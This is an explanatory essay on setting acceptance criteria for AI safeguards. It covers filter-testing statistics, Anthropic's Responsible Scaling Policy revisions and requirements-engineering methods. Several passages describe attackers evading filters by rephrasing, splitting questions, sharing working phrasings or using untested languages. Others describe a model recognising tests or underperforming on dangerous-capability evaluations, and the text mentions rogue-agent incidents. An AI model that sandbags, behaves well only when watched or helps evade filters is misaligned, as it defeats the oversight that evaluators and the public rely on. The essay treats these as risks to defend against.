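For small p, the left side is very close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, the solution is p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean attempts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 clean attempts, or 300,000 with the tenfold safety margin.

The 95% means that if the filter failed once in 10,000 questions or more often, at most 5% of such tests would find no failures. It does not mean the filter has a 95% probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test.

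A test that allows no failures at all is also hard on good filters. A filter that fails only once in 100,000 questions is ten times better than the company needs, but it would still let at least one question through in about a quarter of such tests. The company can be more forgiving if it pays for more attempts:

| Failures allowed | Attempts to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Attempts to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
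|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 628 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 773 | about 77,500 |

The company's earlier requirement, that the filter block at least 99% of a test set, is similar but weaker. A filter that let through 3 questions out of 300 would meet it, even though the upper bound on its true failure rate would be about 2.6%. A criterion should therefore specify whether its figure applies to the questions in the test or to all the questions the test is meant to represent.

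Developers can also invalidate the calculation by accident. If they repair the filter after a failure and rerun the same 30,000 questions, a clean result mainly shows that they fixed the failures they had already seen, so they need new questions for each attempt.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The rule of three accounts for random sampling error, but it cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample, however large. Tests of AI safeguards have at least four problems of this second kind.

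An attacker who wants a forbidden answer will adapt by rephrasing the question, splitting it into innocent-looking parts, or copying a trick that worked for someone else. Once someone finds a phrasing that works, the filter may fail close to 100% of the time against anyone who uses it, even if it blocked 30,000 other questions. The average failure rate over many questions then matters less than the skill and time needed to find such a phrasing.

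Testers can respond by counting attackers instead of questions. The company could hire ten skilled outsiders and give each of them several weeks to get past the filter. This test is far more realistic, but n is only 10. Even if all ten fail, the upper bound on the share of such attackers who would succeed is about 26%. To show directly that the filter stops 99 out of 100, the company would need about 300 skilled attackers to try and all of them to fail. Few companies could find that many people with the right expertise in biology.

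Attempts are also rarely independent. To reach 30,000 questions, testers would probably write a few hundred and have a language model produce variants, for example 100 versions each of 300 questions. The filter will tend to treat versions of the same question alike. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the results within each group are. If ρ is 0.5, the 30,000 attempts are equivalent to roughly 594 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. The correction is only approximate here, and testers who see no failures must assume a value for ρ because they cannot estimate it from their results.

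Real use may include questions that the test does not. Suppose one in every 1,000 weapons-related questions is in a language the testers left out, and the filter misses half of these. The overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 2,000, five times the limit, and no number of clean attempts in the tested languages would reveal it. Testers can reduce this problem by sampling real conversations after release and by testing each language or type of question separately. Separate testing takes much more work, because each group needs its own 30,000 attempts to give the company the same assurance.

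The last problem is that a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a simple filter treats a test question like any other. Suppose a model detects 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only about 300 of 30,000 attempts then provide evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the bound is 1 in 100. If it detects every test, the results provide no such evidence. This effect can also distort the key risk indicator. A model that does worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities may appear to be below the threshold, so the company would not apply the stronger safeguards.

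Campos and colleagues want testers to aim for an upper estimate of a model's abilities and to try as hard to draw them out as a real attacker would. Under the European Commission's Code, companies must also give independent evaluators access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This includes, where available, the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. Reading the chain of thought may help evaluators notice when a model has recognised a test, although a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

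A safety margin can cover some of these errors, but a company would need to know roughly how large they are. In the examples above, related questions weakened the result about fiftyfold and test detection weakened it a hundredfold, so a tenfold margin would not have covered either.

### What to set the criterion on

An acceptance criterion can apply to a model's capabilities, its safeguards, or the residual risk. For the chatbot, the company might accept a model that cannot help a novice make a weapon, a filter that fails less than once in 10,000 questions, or a yearly chance of an attack below 1 in 1,000.

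Capability criteria are the most common in frontier AI, according to the review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Testers can apply them before release without estimating the number of terrorists, and if a model cannot help with a weapon, it hardly matters whether its filter works. But a capability threshold captures whether harm is possible and often leaves out the circumstances that make it likely, such as who is trying to cause it. The same score could mean little risk at one time and much more after a terrorist group has acquired a laboratory. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when the threshold is not directly tied to a concrete accident or harm.

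They also point out that capability criteria do not suit risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. A hiring tool can discriminate without being especially capable. Marta Ziosi, one of these critics, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the EU's Code, so she knows how hard it is to write better criteria. The Code's tiers must refer to capabilities, but companies may also include other measures, such as what a model tends to do.

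Safeguard criteria come closest to what engineers normally test, and a company can keep checking them after release. Campos and colleagues distinguish protections against theft of the model, protections against misuse by its users, and "assurance processes", which would provide positive evidence that a dangerous model will not cause harm. They wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated an assurance process that gives high confidence for language models. A criterion for one type of safeguard may not cover another. For example, the chatbot's filter offers no protection if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. A failure rate also does not measure how bad each failure would be. A filter that fails once in 10,000 questions is more than adequate for a weak model but may be much too lax for one that can design new pathogens.

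Criteria for residual risk cover what people care about, and older industries use them. Ziosi and colleagues cite British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, engineers commonly follow the principle of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", so they are expected to keep making improvements even after they meet the upper limit. An AI company would struggle to show that it had met a similar limit, because it cannot count attacks the way it counts a filter's failures.

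In practice, a company needs more than one kind of criterion and a stated argument that connects them. If it tests only the filter, it should record the estimate of the model's abilities and of its attackers that it used to judge the failure rate acceptable, so that someone can revise the acceptable rate when the estimate changes.

### Adding up acceptable risks

Many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose five companies each release one model, and each company accepts a 1% chance per year of each of four different harms. The chance that at least one of the 20 harms occurs in a given year is about 18% if they are independent, and could be as high as 20%. It would be lower if the harms had a common cause, such as a trick that defeated all five companies' filters, but then several harms could occur at once.

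Campos and colleagues treat a company's risk tolerance as a budget. A developer that wants a model to be better at programming might allocate more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks, leaving less for other dangers. The budget discourages teams from assessing their own risks in isolation and forces managers to decide which benefits are worth the risk. That comparison requires estimates in common units, which companies may not have.

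No one sets such a budget for all companies together. The Code requires a company to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each separate risk, but only the risks from its own model. A regulator could set a total and divide it among companies, but it would then have to decide whether a new company gets a share and whose share shrinks.

Risk can also build up over time. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers increasingly judge a model by its "marginal risk", meaning how much it changes risk relative to a baseline. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. AI developers use different baselines, including human performance, the company's previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline moves with every release, total risk can rise without anyone approving the overall increase. If each of twenty releases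 were 5% riskier than the one before, the risk would end up at about 2.7 times its original level.

There is a reasonable argument for looking at marginal risk, since a company may prevent little harm by withholding a dangerous answer that a rival's chatbot already gives to anyone who asks. But its rivals can reason the same way about the company. A fixed baseline, such as the level of risk in a stated year, would at least show how much total risk had changed.

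A limit per question has a similar weakness. If the number of attackers doubles while the filter still fails once in 10,000 questions, the expected harm doubles too. The company should therefore recalculate the limit when use of the chatbot grows, even if the filter has not changed.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Numerical criteria are useful largely because they help outsiders scrutinize a company's requirements. A regulator who reads that a company expects ten attackers a year can ask how it arrived at that estimate. Some kinds of weakening are also easier to see in numbers. A company that changes its permitted failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 has plainly relaxed it, while a change from "robust" to "appropriate" safeguards could be mistaken for a wording edit.

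Critics can reply that the numbers are spurious. The chatbot calculation ended with exactly 1 in 10,000, but two of the figures behind it were guesses. Specialists who were honest about their uncertainty might say that between 3 and 30 people a year would try, and that between 0.3% and 3% would succeed with the model's help. The filter would then have to stop between about 8 in 9 and 899 in 900 of them, and the test would need between roughly 2,500 and 270,000 clean attempts. A company could choose the end of that range that suits it and present the result as scientific.

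This is a serious objection to a single figure, but it also applies to a verbal rating. Someone who rates the risk of an attack as "moderate" has made the same guesses without writing them down. The range is more useful than either because it shows which guess matters most and whether a decision depends on it. If the filter has passed 300,000 attempts without a failure under realistic conditions, the company can ignore its specialists' disagreement about the number of attackers. If it has passed only 5,000, whether the model is safe enough to release depends on which specialists are right.

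Another worry is that people focus on what they can count. Ziosi and colleagues observe that cost-benefit analysis, which compares options by expected gains and losses, works poorly when uncertainty is high or when nobody can quantify the harms. A company with a detailed failure rate for its filter may give less thought to discrimination or users' trust, for which it has no figure. More careful arithmetic would not solve this, but companies can use written criteria for such harms and have affected people help judge them. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to involve panels of interested groups. They also describe a method from climate planning in which decision-makers test each option against many possible futures instead of one best estimate, but it remains largely untested for frontier AI.

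Companies' numbers are comparable only if the companies share a test, or if an outside body holds the questions and runs them for everyone. This weakens the argument that numbers let people compare companies. If two companies each report that their filters block 99.9% of dangerous questions, but each wrote its own questions, one filter may be worse and have had an easier test. A company can also replace hard questions with easy ones, which relaxes its standard without changing the figure. GovAI's finding about biological risk evaluations suggests that this problem already exists.

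On balance, numerical criteria are worth having where testers can count something, if the company publishes how it chose the attempts and treats 3/n as the best case. The person who approves the release should see the whole range of estimates for the chance of an attack, because a company that reports only the midpoint leaves out the information that would most help someone disagree.

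## Whether to fix criteria in advance

The chatbot company can easily set its filter's permitted failure rate for the next release, because it only has to do so a few weeks before the test. It is harder to decide whether the company should also set requirements years ahead for models that nobody has built yet.

The longest-running trial of that idea in AI is the Responsible Scaling Policy, from which Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

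### The 2023 design

The policy consisted of *if-then commitments*: if a model reaches a specified capability, the company must have specified safeguards in place or stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. Its deployment standard called for filters and other protections against jailbreaks, and its security standard called for protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. ASL-4 and ASL-5 were for more dangerous models, and Anthropic left most of their details for later. In engineering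 terms, each level was a gate, and its standards were the acceptance criteria.

The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it widened. The 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. The written promise was therefore conditional, but many readers took it as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

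Much of what outsiders know about how the policy worked in practice comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky developed the idea with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. He writes that the original aims were to make developers build safeguards urgently, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the dangers. He says that having a company pause alone was never a main aim, although the policy's text implied that Anthropic would do so.

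### The argument for deciding early

The reasoning behind an early, public criterion has four steps:

1. By the time a model nears a threshold, the company has spent heavily on it and rivals are close behind, so its staff will want to conclude that the model is safe enough.
2. If the criterion is vague or private, they can talk themselves into that conclusion without anyone noticing.
3. If it is public and precise, they have to meet it, visibly miss it or visibly change it.
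4. The company should therefore publish it early, before anyone knows which answer will be convenient.

There is good evidence for the commercial pressure. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

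There is also evidence that public criteria expose departures from them. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

But exposure did not stop Anthropic from changing the criteria. It responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval to six months, a large relaxation given that the tests were only three days late. In May 2025, the month it put the ASL-3 protections into effect, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment was public, but outsiders had no power to block it.

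The argument also depends on an assumption missing from its four steps, that the company can identify the right criterion early on. If the company guesses wrong, it has committed itself to the wrong criterion.

### The argument against, from inside the company

Karnofsky thinks companies usually guess wrong when they specify safeguards far in advance. Staff must then work towards whatever the policy says, even when other work would reduce risk more. If they find a rule unreasonable, they may follow its letter and ignore its purpose, which he calls "goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. A burdensome rule that achieves little can also turn colleagues against safety work in general. He concludes that a company should make firm commitments only where it is confident they will still look right later.

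The late tests show how goodharting could happen. Anthropic says its staff used the three extra days to improve the tests, so meeting the deadline would have produced worse evidence. The first policy also called for a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in scale, but the same review shows that a year later Anthropic's methods could not confidently predict a model's abilities that far ahead.

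Karnofsky has a reason to stress the old policy's faults, because he began pushing for the new one in February 2025 and led the work on it. But he is also partly criticising his own design, and he credits the old policy with a success he could easily have left out.

That success was the ASL-3 deployment standard. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models became harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons than they would have been without something like the policy. Largely because of the standard, researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, which screen questions and answers much as the chatbot's filter does. Coordination was at least as important. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked harmless questions, decide exemption requests, and get partners who sold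 the models to apply the same rules. These people had different managers and priorities, and the policy gave them a shared, stated goal.

Writing a public report on how it met the standard helped too. When someone later proposed weakening a protection, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

Even so, Karnofsky is unsure that the result justified the effort. A critic commenting on his account estimates that about ten hours' work will still jailbreak any model, which would hardly delay someone serious about building a weapon. The critic says this estimate comes from only about five hours spent on the question. Their judgments are partly about different things, since a company can greatly improve its safeguards and still not stop a determined attacker.

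The ASL-3 security standard had mixed effects. It led Anthropic to expand its security work and to limit how much data can leave its systems, which makes large files such as a model's weights harder to steal. Karnofsky worries that this focus drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought it didn't cover such employees, in which case Anthropic probably met it without the new limits.

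In Karnofsky's view, the more distant standards did the most harm. People at Anthropic generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope that models would not reach the threshold soon.

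The standards also put pressure on the risk assessment, because the policy would require Anthropic to pause or slow down if staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he would be unlikely to say so if it had.

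On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, its new policy removed that threshold.

This part of the account supports both sides. Supporters of fixed criteria predicted that commercial pressure would distort a company's judgement, and Karnofsky felt that pressure. But it affected the measurement rather than the rule, and it was strong because the rule was strict. When the test for a strict criterion is subjective, commercial pressure can influence the result.

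### The grey zone

Designers of the 2023 policy expected evidence of danger to be fairly clear. A model would cross a threshold, the company would stop or say publicly that continuing was unsafe, and governments would take notice. Karnofsky now thinks there is a wide "grey zone" between the point where a company can no longer show that risk is low and the point where it can show that risk is high.

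His example is ASL-3, a set of protections Anthropic adopted in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial and other work, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

What happens in the grey zone depends on who has the burden of proof. With the same evidence, the chatbot company might stay stopped for years under a rule of "stop unless someone shows it is safe", or carry on for just as long under "continue unless someone shows it is dangerous". A regulator applies the stricter rule to all operators of British oil platforms. But Karnofsky argues that an AI company that stopped alone in the grey zone would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

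Williams and Freund see more value in a pause. They think it would have credibly shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have prompted governments to act. Neither side can cite an example, because no company has paused under such a policy.

Karnofsky's argument concerns whether one company pausing alone would persuade anyone else. It does not show that a model in the grey zone is safe enough to release. The precautionary rule worked for ASL-3 largely because Anthropic, though unable to rule out the risk, could add filters and keep selling the model. When the only remedy is to stop for years, a company that cannot rule out the risk has a strong reason to abandon the rule.

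### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic has revised it four times since, and still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Security against state-backed thieves is now only an industry recommendation, but Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections as its own commitment, whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it might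 lower if rivals did not match them, and now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Three mechanisms are meant to make up for the lost promise. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of dated goals. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments" but says it will openly grade itself on them. In its *Risk Reports*, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead. If part of the reason is that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must approve the report.

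The remaining mechanism is outside review. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to submit a report for it only if the public report was heavily redacted and the model was "highly capable", which was a very high bar. Version 3.2 also let the trust request a review. Karnofsky says the bar is high because suitable reviewers are scarce. Many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may donate to them, which makes reviewers' independence hard to establish.

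In February 2026 Anthropic set a Roadmap goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match everything the participants in its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, could find together. It aimed to finish by 1 January 2027 and had "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. The comparison is demanding, but Anthropic designed, ran and graded the test itself. Another early goal was to launch ambitious security research projects, which a company can do without improving security. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports a later goal of publishing a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

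Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break or avoid through a footnote. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports. They suggest commitments that Anthropic could easily have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases a model above a stated capability.

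The commenter on Karnofsky's account considers the change a broken promise. Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would bind the company, and the commenter's warnings that nobody could achieve state-proof security in time were dismissed. Karnofsky and the commenter agree that the distant standards were infeasible, but Karnofsky sees a first version that needed correcting, while the commenter sees a company that misjudged a fairly ordinary security problem and may do worse on harder ones.

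### A threshold crossed without a pause

One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain.

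On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement. Anthropic based the determination on what it expects from future models, and a day earlier it had written that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold. It has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that the company crossed the threshold in July.

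Karnofsky read the old policy as requiring a pause, or something close to it, after a finding like this. Such a finding now calls for security research, fuller logging of AI development work, alignment assessments, stronger internal testing of safeguards and externally reviewed risk reports. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic has reworded the threshold since February. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes since the previous report to this threshold and to the one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

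Karnofsky predicted that honest findings would be easier to make once they no longer triggered a pause. Anthropic later declared the threshold met based on a forecast, without waiting for proof, which supports his prediction. But companies can face legal action over misleading prospectuses, so securities law may have influenced the declaration as much as the softer policy did.

Anthropic has also slowed down although no rule required it to. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" but that companies need to slow down. According to Lotz, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its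 next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving later models.

These delays weaken the claim that a company will slow down only if it has bound itself beforehand. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reports that the share price jumped on the news. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and objects that by racing to stay ahead the company pushes others to race as well. Neither he nor anyone else outside the company can tell whether six weeks was enough, because Anthropic has not published a level of security or alignment that the model must reach before training starts.

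### What the requirement that worked had in common with its successor

The three older standards and the Roadmap's jailbreak goal differ in how soon they applied, how clear the test was, and whether one company could meet them.

| Requirement | When it applied | Test | Feasible for one company? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 jailbreak protection | Next threshold | Testers try to break the safeguards | Yes, with effort | Focused the company |
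| ASL-3 security | Next threshold | Staff disagreed about insiders | Only on the weaker reading | Mixed |
| ASL-4 and ASL-5 security | Later thresholds | Never clearly defined | Not without a pause or near-pause | Distorted planning and put pressure on assessments |
| Roadmap jailbreak goal | Within a year | Comparison with the bug bounty | Yes, with moderate confidence | Finished early |

Four cases from one company cannot show which of the three features matters most, especially since they mostly occur together. The security standard suggests that being near in time is not enough, since it took effect at the same time as the jailbreak standard and still confused people. The Roadmap goal suggests that staff can concentrate on a target without the threat of a pause, although Anthropic chose a goal it already had a technical plan for.

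The argument for fixed criteria requires only that they be set before anyone knows which answer would be convenient, and for most criteria a few months ahead is early enough. The chatbot company could set a firm failure rate for its next release. For a model two generations away, it could commit to a date for setting the criteria, say three months before training begins, and name who will set them and which outsiders will comment first. It could also promise that any later loosening will apply only to the following model. This would prevent it from loosening a standard in the month the standard takes effect, but still let it correct a bad forecast.

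Feasibility makes a requirement useful for directing staff, but not sufficient for safety. Karnofsky says he does not think achievable goals can be derived from asking how to keep absolute risk low. A company can therefore meet every goal on its Roadmap while the risk stays above any level the public would accept. If no company can by itself prevent the theft of a dangerous model, the requirement to prevent it is still correct, but it is addressed to the wrong party. Anthropic writes that third parties with authority over all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to implement its industry recommendations. Until such third parties exist, no company, including Anthropic, has to follow the recommendations.

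## Assumptions and how to keep track of them

Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on the assumption that evidence of danger would be fairly clear when it arrived. This assumption turned out to be wrong, and better wording of the safeguards could not have fixed it. Requirements engineers have a short formula for this kind of failure, where people build a system exactly as specified and it still doesn't do what they wanted.

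### What a specification takes for granted

Two software researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, set out the formula in a 1997 paper called "Four dark corners of requirements engineering":

K, S ⊢ R

In the formula K, S ⊢ R, R is the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to be true in the world. Zave writes that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". S is the specification, which describes what the machine must do solely in terms of the signals that pass between it and its environment. K is domain knowledge, the facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who accepts K and S can deduce R without further facts. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the formula to software students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation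 Formula".

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as an example. A sensor at each floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below floor level, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the software turns the motor off as soon as the sensor switches on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If worn brakes let the car rise 10 inches instead of 8, the software does what it did before, but the car stops 1.75 inches too high and passengers may trip.

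Jackson's best-known example is an aircraft landing. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft by directing some of the engines' thrust forwards. It is dangerous in flight, so the software must prevent pilots from using it until they have landed. The software cannot observe the runway directly, but it can receive pulses from a sensor on the wheels.

- **R:** Pilots can use reverse thrust if, and only if, the aircraft is moving on the runway.
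- **K1:** The sensor sends pulses if, and only if, the wheels are turning.
- **K2:** The wheels are turning if, and only if, the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- **S:** The software allows reverse thrust if, and only if, it receives pulses.

S ties reverse thrust to the pulses, K1 ties the pulses to the wheels, and K2 ties the wheels to movement on the runway, so R follows. But on a wet runway the tyres can slide on a film of water without turning, which makes K2 false. The aircraft is moving but the sensor sends no pulses, so the software blocks reverse thrust, as S requires, even though the pilots badly need it. Testers could try every possible pattern of pulses without finding a fault in the software. The example simplifies an accident at Warsaw in 1993, when an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway and two people died.

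### The same formula for the chatbot filter

The chatbot company's requirement, R, is that the chance of its chatbot enabling a biological attack stays at or below 1 in 1,000 per year. Its specification, S, is that the filter lets through no more than 1 in 10,000 questions of the kind the outside specialists wrote. To infer R from S, the company made several assumptions about the world. The table gives one way each assumption could be false and roughly what the yearly chance of an attack would then be, using the same invented figures as before.

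| Fact in K | How it could be false | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses the model goes through the filter | A partner's app bypasses it, and one of the ten attackers uses that app | 1 in 100 |
| Attackers ask the kinds of question in the test set | They use a language that the specialists left out and the filter misses | Up to 1 in 10 |
| Each question is a fresh attempt | Someone posts a phrasing that works, and all ten attackers copy it | 1 in 10 |
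| Only answers that look dangerous are any help | Attackers assemble a method from harmless-looking answers | Up to 1 in 10 |
| One attacker in 100 would succeed with free help | A more capable version of the model raises this to three in 100 | 3 in 1,000 |
| About ten people a year will try | A new terrorist movement raises this to 50 | 5 in 1,000 |

In every row, the filter still passes its test. The testers send the specialists' questions through the filter, and it blocks them as it did before.

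The company is worse off than the aircraft designer in one respect, because attackers look for false assumptions, whereas it is only by chance that a wet runway defeats a design that depends on turning wheels. Jackson writes that K must describe the surroundings as they will be once the machine is in use, and that changes in people's habits are especially hard to predict. A test set based on how people asked about weapons before the filter existed may not resemble what they ask after a month of refusals.

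The formula can also show that no software could meet a requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift cannot detect which passenger pressed which button, so the customer would have to change the lift as well as its software. A similar problem arises if the chatbot is required to help vaccine researchers but refuse terrorists who type the same question. The company would need something beyond the text, such as a check on users' identities.

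A mathematical proof still depends on K. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, proposes checking the behaviour of AI systems with machine-verified proofs while they run. He writes that a formal certificate establishes only what its specification expresses, "under its stated assumptions". He therefore keeps the assumptions, specification and certificate together under one version number so that a change to any of them is visible, but notes that recording a change does not prove that the old guarantees still hold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robotics, similarly treats evidence from tests as valid only while the people operating a robot keep the stated assumptions true.

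No one can write down all of K because, as Jackson concedes, any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. The company therefore has to decide which assumptions to focus on.

### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and others at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for making that choice while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The usual method was to extend current trends into one likely future, which worked badly once the Cold War ended. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, started from what an organisation could know, namely the assumptions in its existing plans. Their method has five steps:

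1. List the assumptions, including those that nobody has stated.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event during the planning period would make it false.
3. Define *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is failing.
4. Choose *shaping actions* to keep the assumption true.
5. Choose *hedging actions* to prepare for its failure.

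Dewar's later *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates the steps with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes good weather, and a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. It also assumes that an unreliable car will get the host there. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedge. Dewar finds that people think of shaping actions more easily than hedges. To find a hedge, planners have to imagine that the assumption has already failed and ask what they would wish they had done.

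For the chatbot company, a bug bounty on the filter is a shaping action because it helps staff close gaps before attackers share them. A switch that makes the chatbot refuse all questions on a chosen topic is a hedge because it limits the harm when the filter fails, without making failure less likely.

Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not be "the product of a deliberate attempt to mislead". They had military opponents in mind, but the warning applies at least as well to AI. An attacker who has found a way past the filter has good reason to hide it, and a model that recognises tests can produce reassuring results. A company should therefore be cautious about any signpost that consists only of an absence of bad news.

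According to Dewar, the organisations that have used this method on real plans include all four main US armed services, at least two foreign militaries, a large water district and a Fortune 100 company. He says that a typical exercise uncovers one or two load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions that the planners had not stated. In 1987, for example, his team noticed that a proposed Army doctrine assumed the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the Army changed the doctrine to address this. In late 2000 the team told a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue, but the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn.

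These cases show that the method finds hidden assumptions, but they do not show that organisations do better by using it. Dewar accepts that prevented surprises are hard to count. In 1993 he and his colleagues wrote that nothing done in the short term could "prove" a planning method, and proposed to judge theirs by whether planners found it useful. That is a weak test, since planners can find a method useful without making better decisions. The examples also come from the people who invented the method. Their example of the manufacturer is an honest choice, though, because it shows an organisation learning of a bad assumption too late to do much about it.

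### A complete assumption record

Applying these steps requires recording the results in a form others can use. The record below covers one assumption behind the chatbot filter, and all its figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Real attackers ask the kinds of question that are in the specialists' test set. |
| Evidence | In September, specialists took 400 weapons-related questions that the filter had blocked and matched 388 of them (97%) to a category in the test set. |
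| Confidence | Moderate, because the sample leaves out questions that the filter failed to recognise. |
| What relies on it | The failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the estimated yearly chance of an attack, and the decision to release the chatbot. |
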